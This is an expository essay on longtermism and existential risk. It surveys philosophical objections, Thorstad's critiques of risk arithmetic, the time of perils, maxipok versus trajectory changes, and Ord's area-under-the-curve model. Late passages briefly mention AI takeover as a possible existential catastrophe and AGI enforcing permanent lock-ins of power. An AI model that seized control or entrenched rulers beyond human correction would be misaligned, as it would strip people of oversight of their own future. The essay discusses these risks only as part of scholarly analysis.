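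In her main case, 100 million people each have a 0.005% risk of a fatal disease, which a cheap pill would remove. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment would almost certainly cure him. There is only enough money to treat Arthur or to give everyone else the pill. The pill would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but it would raise each person's chance of survival by only 0.005 percentage points. If claims are judged by each person's prospects beforehand, Arthur's is far stronger than any of theirs.

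A contractualist can instead look at how things will turn out. If the 100 million risks are independent, about 5,000 people will die without the pill, and their claims are as strong as Arthur's. But extinction risks are shared. An asteroid, for example, would hit everyone or no one. If the disease worked the same way, there would be a 99.995% chance that the pill saved nobody, and Arthur's claim would again be stronger. Curran concludes that efforts to protect the far future usually create only very weak claims. She reaches the same conclusion in *Longtermism and aggregation* about theories that allow some adding up of claims.

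Curran recognises that the argument may have implausible implications. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing a city of ten million people, and protecting the city would use up the money needed to save one patient, Donald. The expected toll is again 5,000, and the risk is again shared. Yet it seems absurd that the government would have to save Donald instead of protecting the city. Curran replies that governments run programmes that protect many places. With 10,000 cities like this one, the chance of at least one eruption is over 99%, so the programme can be expected to save real people. She doubts that anyone could combine enough long-term projects to be similarly confident, because each changes the probabilities so little.

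She admits that the reply has gaps. A programme with a 70% chance of saving lives still seems worthwhile, but the people it would help have weaker claims than Donald, and a useless project could be justified by adding it to a successful programme. Suppose also that the chance of extinction this century is 6% and a government could halve it. This would save an expected 240 million of the people alive today, but each person's chance of survival would rise by only three percentage points, so under this reply Donald would still come first. Kowalczyk's rescue case, in which people choose before they know who is in danger, supports the opposite conclusion. The extinction example seems to count more against refusing to add up claims than against preventing extinction.

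Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, takes a more favourable view from within an ethics of duties and rights. He argues that people in the distant future already have moral status as "expected persons", which gives them at least some rights now.

Charlotte Unruh rejects the principle about high stakes itself. In *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, another chapter of the 2025 collection, she argues that the duty to help others is limited. People should help often enough, but they have some freedom to choose whom and how, even when a better option would involve little sacrifice. On this view, saving resources for the distant future is one of many acceptable ways to do good.

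The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell answers her in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*. He imagines someone with a finger on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning person. It would be indecent to refuse to press it because one's own cause is music. If a second button supported the arts and only one button could work, some people might think it permissible to choose the arts over saving one life, but not over preventing a genocide. Chappell adds that good people want to know what they have most reason to do, not only what is permissible. A commenter on his post raised a better objection, credited to Mogensen, which Chappell's examples do not settle: the value of outcomes might add up across people even though the reasons to act do not.

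Riedener instead looks for reasons to care less about people in the far future than even about strangers today. One is *authenticity*. He describes Leah, who teaches Zen but privately finds meditation tedious and does not understand its philosophy. Her life seems inauthentic because she promotes something whose value she cannot appreciate. People in a million years may enjoy art made for senses that nobody has yet, or forms of friendship that would appal us. Riedener argues that someone who works for their benefit is in Leah's position or a worse one, since Leah at least knows what she is promoting.

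The other reason is *meaning*. Egan donates sperm, and Djamila raises the resulting child, Imani, with great care. Imani's good life adds more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, because it reflects Djamila's values and efforts. Anyone who affects a life a million years from now is much more like Egan, because many other causes will also shape that life.

A longtermist can reply that even if these considerations made future people count for 100,000 times less, there could be enough of them to outweigh people alive today. According to a *Summary* of Mogensen's work on moral demands, the same is true of self-interest, since people would have to give their own lives about a hundred million times the weight of a future life to escape the demands of the far future. Riedener therefore proposes, in place of a fixed discount, that at some point people may put their contemporaries first however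 many future lives are at stake, because a life spent entirely on the far future would be alienating. He still thinks society should do much more for the far future than it does now.

His argument is weaker for suffering than for happiness. He assumes that the good things in future lives will be strange to us, but pain and captivity would be familiar enough, and someone trying to prevent a permanent tyranny understands the harm it would do. His argument also gives no reason to neglect an extinction that could happen soon, since the eight billion people killed would be our contemporaries.

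## How much is it worth to lower existential risk?

If adding happy lives makes the world better, as the total view implies, most of the value of preventing extinction lies in the people who would live later. Bostrom gave the best-known estimate in 2013. He assumed that a billion people at a time would live on Earth for another billion years, which he considered conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. If each person lives for a century, that comes to

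10⁹ lives per century × 10⁷ centuries = 10¹⁶ lives.

Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would therefore save a hundred million (10⁸) lives in expectation.

Greaves and MacAskill develop this reasoning in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. Strong longtermism, as they define it, concerns the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society should spend its money. It holds that in those decisions, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They count the far future as beginning about a century from now.

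Their benchmark for near-term good is malaria bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000. Spending $1 billion on nets would save 250,000 lives. If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, spending $1 billion on preventing extinction does more good as long as it lowers the risk by more than 2.5 in a billion. Greaves and MacAskill also list much larger futures:

| Where people live | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
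|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The expected number of future lives depends almost entirely on the largest future that someone takes at all seriously. A 0.01% chance that people fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected number, while a 50% chance that nobody will live in the future only halves it.

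### Risk per century and risk over all centuries

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts the total view and expected value reasoning for the sake of argument but disputes the numbers. For simplicity, he treats every existential catastrophe as an extinction.

His first objection concerns the difference between period risk, the chance of extinction in one century, and cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at some point over many centuries. If the period risk is always r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is

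1 − (1 − r)^N.

A risk of 1% per century adds up to about 63% over a hundred centuries. The future Bostrom considers lasts ten million centuries, and if the risk in each century is r, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach even 10⁻⁸, r has to fall to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, or roughly one in 540,000 (Thorstad's working paper prints 1.6 × 10⁻⁶). Ord's estimate for this century, one in six, is about 90,000 times as high. A seemingly tiny cut in cumulative risk may therefore require an enormous cut in the risk in every century, and people today have little influence over the risk a million centuries from now.

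Ord replied in a comment on the online version of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that the donor's project does not have to cause this fall in risk. Bostrom's reasoning requires only some chance, perhaps one in a million, that risk will fall that far for other reasons.

Ord is right about what the project has to achieve, but its value also depends on q, the probability that humanity lasts the whole billion years if it survives this century. Cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ saves about q × 10⁸ lives from that long future. That is ten million lives if q is 10%, but a hundred if q is one in a million.

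Ord cites the nautilus family of shellfish, which has survived for about 500 million years, as evidence that such low risks occur. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even if every animal family had a yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million, ten times the rate Ord has in mind, about 0.7% of them would last that long by luck.

### Why a constant risk makes safety worth so little

What if risk never falls? Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) works this out with a simple model, which Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that the chance of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is

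v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it brings v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for the rest of the future, which add up to v/r. The cut is therefore worth

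fr × v/r = fv.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. Removing it completely is worth one century, which is still a great deal. A century with ten billion people alive contains a trillion life-years, so cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 100 billion life-years, but cutting it by one part in a trillion is worth only one.

The model also implies that reducing risk by a given amount is worth less when the risk is higher, contrary to a common assumption. A cut of one percentage point is worth half a century if the risk is 2% but only 0.05 centuries if it is 20%, because in the more dangerous world something else will probably kill everyone soon. Ord had made the same point in *The Precipice*.

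Thorstad then supposes that later centuries are worth more than this one, for example because more people live in them. A 10% cut in this century's risk then has the following value, as a multiple of the present century's value.

| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
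| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth strengthens the case for reducing existential risk, but much less if the risk is high. Making the reduction permanent also helps less than one might expect. With no growth and a 20% risk per century, lowering the risk in every century by 10% is worth 0.56 centuries, and lowering it by 90% is worth 45.

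### The $250 billion biosecurity programme

Thorstad's second objection is that estimates for one danger often ignore all the others. His example is a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological extinction by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, which is 10¹⁶ life-years. If there are 0.02 such catastrophes per century, their formula gives a cost per life-year of

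$250 billion / (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01) = $0.125.

But suppose the total risk of extinction is 20% per century, and biology accounts for two percentage points of that. Cutting the biological part by 1% lowers the total from 20% to 19.98%. Even if the cut lasts forever, it raises the expected length of the future only from 4 centuries to about 4.005. The extra 0.005 centuries contain 5 billion life-years, so each one costs $50, or 400 times the original estimate.

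The first objection then applies too. If the programme protects only this century, it cuts the total risk by a thousandth and is worth a thousandth of a century. The cost rises to $250 per life-year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the number of biological catastrophes in three ways, and the other two gave much lower figures:

| Catastrophes per century | Original cost per life-year | With a 20% total risk, permanent cut | With a 20% total risk, one-century cut |
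|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $63,000 to $3.1 million |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 |

The best global health charities buy a life-year for about $100, so few of the corrected figures beat them. Many governments, however, will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a life-year. The programme easily meets that standard on the first row, but on the others it is either doubtful or fails. The results also depend on the choice of 20% for total risk. With a total risk of 1%, a permanent cut on the first row costs only $0.25 to $0.50.

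Ord defends the original assumption about the length of the future. A million years is a typical lifespan for a species, and even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would raise the expected lifespan above that. He is more interested in a problem Thorstad mentions only in a footnote. The study estimates the danger and the size of the future separately and multiplies the results, but dangerous worlds tend to have short futures. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. One has a 4% biological risk and a future of 10¹³ life-years, and the other has no biological risk and a future of 2 × 10¹⁶. Multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of 2 × 10¹⁴ life-years, but the true expected loss is 2 × 10¹¹, a thousand times smaller.

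### A shrinking population

Thorstad's third objection is that the number of people the Earth could support is a poor guide to how many will live. The global fertility rate has fallen from more than five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and most demographers expect the population to peak by 2100 and then decline. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if fertility settled at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born.

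A simple sum shows why the total is so low. Suppose that four billion people are born in the present generation and that each generation has 80% as many births as the one before. The total is then

4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 billion.

If there will be 30 billion future people instead of 10¹⁶, Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in existential risk saves on average 300 future lives instead of 100 million. It also saves on average 80 people alive today, who are no longer a negligible part of the total.

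Thorstad disputes the view that groups that have many children, such as strict religious communities, will reverse the decline. He argues that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that children do not reliably copy their parents' family size. He also doubts that technology will help, since washing machines and disposable nappies made raising children easier without increasing birth rates.

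These are good reasons to expect the population to decline over the next few centuries, but weaker reasons to expect the decline to continue until nobody is left. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the population settles at a billion and stays there for a million years. That possibility alone adds 100 billion expected lives, more than three times Geruso and Spears's highest total. Ord thinks the number of people a place can support is a rough guide to its long-run population, but probably a better one than extending today's birth rates for millions of years.

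### The time of perils

The most important reply to Thorstad is that the risk of extinction may be high now and very low later. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. Suppose this period lasts N centuries with a risk of r in each, and the risk then falls permanently to a lower level, s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

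fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and is always less than f centuries. The second term is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of the safe future. If r is 20%, a 10% cut in this century's risk has the following value in centuries.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
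| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period therefore has to be short and the later risk very low. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend should try hard to survive it. If the danger lasted all year, they would almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time they had.

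Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting lasting safety are too weak, including the idea that humanity will become wiser or more united. Two countries each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a government that cared about everyone would have at most about seven times as many people to protect as either country's government does, which would not reduce risk thousands of times over.

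Another reason comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies gain less from extra consumption and so spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a method for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could also send one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which they have not done so far.

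Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes at only one in 10,000 this century. An engineered disease or a hostile superintelligent system that could kill everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars as well.

Risk would also have to stay low. If one generation runs a 10% risk, about 100,000 others would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. Each of them would bear only a small part of the loss from extinction and could not punish later generations for being careless. Ord has suggested a constitution for humanity that would give all generations a limited risk budget to share.

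### How much confidence in lasting safety is enough?

The time of perils may be doubtful without being impossible, and even a small chance of it can account for most of the expected value of lowering existential risk. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) supposes a 10% chance that humanity could ever reduce the risk almost to zero, and a 10% chance that, if one disaster is averted, nothing else kills everyone first. Together these assumptions lower the value of averting the disaster only a hundredfold, which hardly matters if the future could contain 10⁵² people.

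This reply works with much smaller futures too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk will stay at 20% forever and a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after two centuries. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 160 ≈ 16 centuries,

and nearly all of that comes from the less likely possibility. With only a 1% chance of lasting safety, the cut is still worth 1.7 centuries, or 17 times the value under constant risk. Neither chance is tiny, so this much of the argument does not depend on fanaticism. Bentham's Bulldog does rely on it when he adds a one in a trillion chance of far larger populations, or a chance of infinite value.

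A commenter on *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replied that the argument now has an extra premise. Besides the claims that technology is dangerous and that many people could live in the future, it depends on some technology, presumably advanced AI, that could remove almost every other danger. People who doubt that such a technology will ever exist have less reason to accept the conclusion.

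*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, gives reasons to expect risk to fall. Nuclear war is a danger for as long as the weapons exist, but creating superintelligent AI might be dangerous only once. If that transition carries a 10% risk, humanity has a 90% chance of getting through it. Modelling the danger as a 10% risk in each of ten centuries would lower that chance to 35%. A benign superintelligence might also prevent other catastrophes. The post puts the chance of lasting safety at 5 or 10%, which its author admits is a subjective judgement.

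It also argues that people should allow for uncertainty about the rate of extinction. At Stern's 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the chance is 18%. Allowing for uncertainty therefore makes a long future more probable, but it does not change Thorstad's main result. If the risk is constant at some unknown rate, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is still worth f centuries, whatever the rate. The cut is worth more if later centuries may be safer than this one.

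Ord commented that assuming a permanently high risk would be contentious. Someone replied by asking why, and called this the heart of the disagreement, which seems right. There is no record of technologically advanced civilisations to settle the question, so both sides have to rely on the kinds of judgement used to estimate the risk itself.

### Tarsney's model

In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) asks whether people can predict their effects on the far future well enough for longtermism to be true. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One gives people alive today a total of 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other slightly raises the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years, but later events that would cancel this effect occur at a yearly rate r.

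In the version that Thorstad examines, people then spread out from the Earth at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star they settle is worth a twentieth as much as the Earth. At a speed of s, the number of stars reached after t years grows roughly with (st)³. Weighting this by the chance e^(−rt) that humanity is still there, and adding up over all years, gives

s³ × (6 / r⁴), multiplied by a constant.

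Preventing extinction is the better use of the money if r is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% a century. The far-future benefit is inversely proportional to the fourth power of r, so halving r makes the benefit 16 times as large.

Thorstad assumes slower expansion, in which settlers need a thousand years to fill a planet before anyone wants to leave, and the next star is five light-years away. The frontier then moves at one two-hundredth of the speed of light, a twentieth of the earlier speed. This lowers the break-even risk by a factor of 20^(3/4), or about 9.5, to roughly 0.14% a century.

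Tarsney also considers uncertainty about the parameters. Suppose there is a 99% chance that r is one in 1,000 a year and a 1% chance that it is one in 100,000. The 1% chance alone makes preventing extinction about 330 times as good as helping people today if expansion is faster, but only about 4% as good if it is slower. If the 1% chance is instead that r is one in a million, preventing extinction is hundreds of times as good even with the slower expansion.

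Tarsney concludes that longtermism looks robust for anyone who simply maximises expected value. But on some plausible views of the world, its advantage depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Someone who rejects fanaticism could then reasonably refuse to act on longtermism.

### Extinction compared with smaller catastrophes

Even if preventing extinction is extremely valuable, something else might be just as good. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, assume that governments divide their safety budgets so as to save as many living people as possible. An extra dollar then saves the same expected number of living people whichever danger it goes towards. A philanthropist who also cares about later generations should therefore compare dangers by their *long-term value ratio*:

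share of all present and future lives lost / share of present lives lost.

The ratio is 1 for extinction. For a war that kills 40% of humanity, it is at most 0.001 if the population recovers within a thousand years and humanity lasts a million years. But if the population stays 40% smaller forever, the ratio is also 1, and preventing the war is as good a use of money as preventing extinction.

The ratio can exceed 1. If a disaster kills workers but spares machines, wages rise, and parents lose more pay for time spent raising children. In one of Alexandrie and Eden's models, this can lower birth rates so much that the permanent fall in population is proportionally larger than the initial loss. Even in the Malthusian model, where the population recovers, permanently increasing the supply of natural resources could benefit the long run as much as saving lives.

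This argument challenges the special priority given to preventing extinction, but not Bostrom's estimate of how bad extinction would be. It also relies heavily on the assumption about government budgets. If governments spend too little on preventing the rare disasters that could kill everyone, even counting only people alive today, a philanthropist's dollar may do more good there. The two kinds of danger are also hard to separate in practice, since better vaccines make both mild and extinction-level pandemics less likely.

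### Which assumptions decide the dispute?

We can compare the assumptions directly using the $250 billion biosecurity programme. Suppose it cuts this century's biological risk by 1%, the total risk is now 20% per century, and ten billion people are alive at any time. "Lasting safety" means that the total risk falls to 0.01% after two centuries. Without it, the total risk stays at 20%.

| Chance of lasting safety | Cost per life-year if biological risk is 2% | Cost per life-year if it is 0.014% |
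|---|---|---|
| 0 | $250 | $36,000 |
| 1% | $15 | $2,100 |
| 10% | $1.55 | $220 |
| 100% | $0.16 | $22 |

If the biological risk is 2%, the programme needs only about a 0.1% chance of lasting safety to match global health charities at $100 per life-year. If the risk is 0.014%, it needs about a 22% chance. Thorstad's case is therefore weak against someone who thinks a project can remove substantial risk cheaply, and much stronger when the danger is small or hard to reduce.

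A permanently shrinking population would limit how many future life-years the programme could protect. If only 25 billion more people will ever be born, and each lives for 80 years, they will live two trillion years in total. On the higher estimate of biological risk, the programme would then cost about $625 per future life-year, even if later centuries were perfectly safe. Someone who expects a decline but sees even a modest chance of a lasting recovery would get a much lower cost.

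Thorstad found three neglected factors and infers that there are probably others. That is a reason to distrust any precise figure, but not to expect the next correction to lower it. His own constant-risk model leaves out the possibility of lasting safety, and adding a 10% chance of it makes the programme about 160 times as valuable.

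## Is avoiding existential catastrophe the only thing that matters for the long run?

People who want to benefit the far future can try to make an existential catastrophe less likely, or try to make the future better if no such catastrophe happens. Under Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, they should do the first, by maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

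The reasoning is simplest if all OK futures are about equally good. Suppose each is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth 0. The expected value of the future is then 100 times the probability of an OK future, so maximising that probability also maximises expected value, without any need to compare one OK future with another. In 2003 Bostrom concluded that for utilitarians who add up everyone's well-being, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

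MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that Maxipok can mislead even people who accept strong longtermism. In their main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If the future is otherwise worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it, yet Maxipok recommends the world government.

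To separate the two effects, let P₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone does nothing useful, and K₀ the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. Let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities if the person acts. The action changes expected value by

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

MacAskill and Assadi call the first term the action's *existential impact* and the second its *trajectory impact*. For the world government, these are 0.01 × 100 = +1 and 1 × (95 − 100) = −5.

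### When the rule gives the wrong answer

Whether maxipok leads to the wrong choice depends on how good the middling futures are. In this invented example, someone can fund either work against pandemics or efforts to improve political institutions before they become permanent.

| Action | Existential catastrophe (worth 0) | Mediocre future (worth 60) | Excellent future (worth 100) | Expected value |
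|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 45% | 45% | 72 |
| Prevent pandemics | 4% | 48% | 48% | 76.8 |
| Improve institutions | 10% | 25% | 65% | 80 |

Preventing pandemics lowers existential risk the most, but improving institutions has the higher expected value.

If the mediocre future were worth 97, preventing pandemics would be better than improving institutions, by 94.6 to 89.3, and maxipok would give the right answer. Maxipok would also be right if the mediocre future were worth only 2. The usual definitions count a permanent loss of that size as an existential catastrophe, so improving institutions would cut existential risk from 55% to 35%, while preventing pandemics would cut it only to 52%.

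The rule therefore fails only if the mediocre future is too good to count as a catastrophe but worth less than about 74. Ord suggests in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that at most about a tenth of the future's value could remain after an existential catastrophe. On that threshold, maxipok gives the wrong answer for any value from 10 to 74. If losing half the value counts as a catastrophe, the range shrinks to between 50 and 74. This is a strong reply on Bostrom's behalf, because many of the lock-ins that people fear most, such as a permanent tyranny, are already existential catastrophes.

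### Are most futures either excellent or nearly worthless?

Maxipok would be safe to follow if, whatever people did, the future were almost certain to have either close to zero value or close to some very high value. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption *Dichotomy*. Bostrom acknowledged in 2013 that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories".

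He also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually approach the best possible course, much as a planet captures any object that comes close enough. Growing wealth might have this effect. Suppose that once someone has spent x units on herself, another unit is worth 1/x to her, while a unit spent on doing good is always worth 0.001. She will spend her first thousand units on herself and everything else on doing good. Even though she cares only slightly about good causes, if she has a billion units she will give them 99.9999% of her wealth.

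MacAskill and Assadi argue that someone may be wrong about what is good and build endless temples to their favourite god. Others may want to collect star systems as some people now collect stamps, and never tire of it. An immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid moral arguments in case they changed his mind.

A limit on how valuable the future can be could also produce a dichotomy, if most surviving civilisations would come close to that limit. The idea has some appeal, since few people would give up a guaranteed utopia of a hundred billion happy people for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But to produce a dichotomy, the limit has to be low enough for most futures to approach it and high enough that the present world has not already done so.

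Suffering makes it harder to defend a limit on how good the future can be. A hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad, so there is probably no matching limit on how bad the future can be. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If the utopia is close to the upper limit, a future that used all of them to produce suffering would be over 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a tiny chance of such a future could then make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and maxipok would be wrong for a different reason.

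The remaining defence is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than nearly any other likely use, so that a civilisation that missed it would achieve almost nothing by comparison. The evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But people's perception of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work similarly. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about this defence.

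They have a better argument against Dichotomy, which applies even if the best use of resources is vastly better than the rest. Different groups may control different parts of space. If groups that pursue the best use hold 30% of the resources, the future will have about 30% of the value it could have had, and that share need not be close to zero or 100%.

If the future were divided among a huge number of independent groups, good and bad regions might instead average out, giving nearly all surviving futures a similar total value. Dichotomy would still fail, because it requires that nobody can move the clusters, and people could raise the average by spreading better values before the groups separated.

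Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Someone who gives equal credence to a distribution with two sharp peaks and to an even spread should spread half of her probability evenly across outcomes, including the middling ones. This argument could fail if the best futures would be enormously better in a dichotomous world, because that world could then dominate the expected value. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. A theory on which the best futures are another hundred times better would dominate instead, unless she thought it a hundred times less likely, and repeating this step leads to something like the St Petersburg gamble.

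### Can anything except extinction last?

Middling futures matter to decisions only if people today can affect which one happens. MacAskill and Assadi think a lock-in, a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, is at least as likely this century as extinction. One route is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across almost all mental tasks. Rulers could have such a system enforce a constitution. It could store copies of itself in many places and check them against the original, so its goals would never drift. Another route is space settlement. If a group can defend a star system against much stronger attackers, the first division of space could be permanent.

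Earlier events could decide who controls these lock-ins. A dictator might take power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and have AGI before they end. MacAskill and Assadi therefore suggest delaying some irreversible choices, for example with a temporary ban on claiming resources in space or with treaties that expire unless governments renew them. They also suggest improving the choices, for example by spreading power over AGI among several countries and companies or carefully deciding what rights digital minds should have.

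Most attempts to shape the distant future have failed. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) doubts that lock-ins deserve as much attention as extinction. AGI could make rulers immortal, removing a common reason dictatorships fall, but new technology has also repeatedly upset the balance of power. She adds that preventing extinction may not have a lasting effect either, since humanity could die out a few decades later.

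This last point weakens the contrast. Thorstad argues that preventing extinction has enormous value only if later risks become very low. A commenter on Hutchinson's post notes that if spreading to other stars made humanity that safe, it might also preserve people's ideas and social structures.

In the same discussion, MacAskill estimates a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will prevent life from Earth from ever reaching the stars, partly because an AI that took over would probably go there itself. He estimates a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation, though he thinks fewer such events have predictable effects. If the rarer event would destroy all of the future's value, the more common one has to change that value by an average of about 2% to matter as much. But MacAskill's larger figure includes AI takeovers, many of which would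 be existential catastrophes, so his comparison is a better argument against focusing on extinction than against maxipok.

Someone who thinks that only extinction has lasting effects shouldn't follow maxipok either. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this view supports only the survival of some civilisation descended from ours. It gives no reason to prevent an AI takeover if the machines would continue that civilisation.

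### A rule of thumb or a theory?

MacAskill and Assadi argue against a more precise version of maxipok than Bostrom's. Under this version, in the decisions that matter most for the far future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best on existential impact. "Near-best" might mean achieving 90% of the greatest possible benefit, and "close to near-best" 88%. Improving institutions in the table above is a counterexample, since it is the best action overall but has no existential impact.

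Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, so a few counterexamples do not refute it. It is a good rule if people do better by following it than by following another. A weaker form of Dichotomy may be enough to show this: *most* foreseeable lock-ins that rule out the best futures also destroy nearly all of the future's value.

MacAskill and Assadi would replace maxipok with a broader rule of avoiding bad lock-ins and improving any that do occur. They want altruists to work on "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This rule covers cases that maxipok misses, but it is harder to follow because people have to judge which values and institutions are better. Rival governments could agree to prevent extinction far more easily than they could agree on a permanent constitution. The argument shows that reducing existential risk should not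 be the only goal, but it does not show that the broader rule would lead to better decisions in practice.

### The area under the curve

Ord's chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* gives a way to compare these options. He draws a curve showing the value of humanity at each moment, with time on the horizontal axis. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve. If the future lasts T years and has an average value of v̄ per year, then

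V = v̄ × T.

The method works only if we can add up value year by year, which rules out a limit on the total value of history. It also gives later years the same weight as earlier ones.

Ord examines four simple ways to change the curve. An *advancement* shifts it to the left, so that everything happens sooner. A *speed-up* compresses it, as when a better-organised society achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101. A *gain* raises the whole curve by a fixed amount, for example by saving a species or a work of art that will have the same value every year. An *enhancement* raises every point by the same percentage, perhaps because better values guide humanity from then on.

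Suppose humanity is worth v₀ = 1 unit a year today and v₁ = 10 units a year at the end, with an average of 8 over a million years. Its future is then worth 8 million units. If the end date is fixed, the changes have the following values.

| Change | Formula | Units added | Scales with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | (v₁ − v₀) × 1 | 9 | Final value minus today's |
| Gain of 0.01 units a year | 0.01 × T | 10,000 | Duration |
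| Speed-up of 1% | (v₁ − v̄) × (1 − 1/1.01) × T | 20,000 | Duration, and final value minus average |
| Enhancement of 1% | 0.01 × v̄ × T | 80,000 | Duration and average value |
| 1% better odds of surviving a danger now | 0.01 × v̄ × T | 80,000 | Duration and average value |

In the last row, "1% better" means a rise from, say, 80% to 80.8%. The table gives values for a future in which humanity survives the present danger. Allowing for that danger would shrink every row by the same proportion. If the future lasted a billion years, with the same values per year, the advancement would still be worth 9 units, while every other change would be worth a thousand times its value in the table.

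Lowering existential risk and enhancing the future therefore have the same mathematical form, and the better choice is the one that produces the larger percentage improvement. The world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example multiplies the chance of survival by 100/99 and the value of everything afterwards by 0.95, which leaves about 96% of the original expected value. If later risks stay high, T is short and both kinds of work are worth less, but a 1% improvement from either is still equally good.

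Ord thinks risk reduction has a practical advantage, because an enhancement counts as permanent only if it would never have happened otherwise. Most discoveries don't qualify, since someone else would have made them later. Even agriculture arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only made later developments happen sooner. Preventing extinction is more likely to have a permanent effect, because nobody could reverse an extinction. Improving values or institutions just before they are locked in could also have a permanent effect, which is why so much of MacAskill and Assadi's case depends on whether lock-ins are coming.

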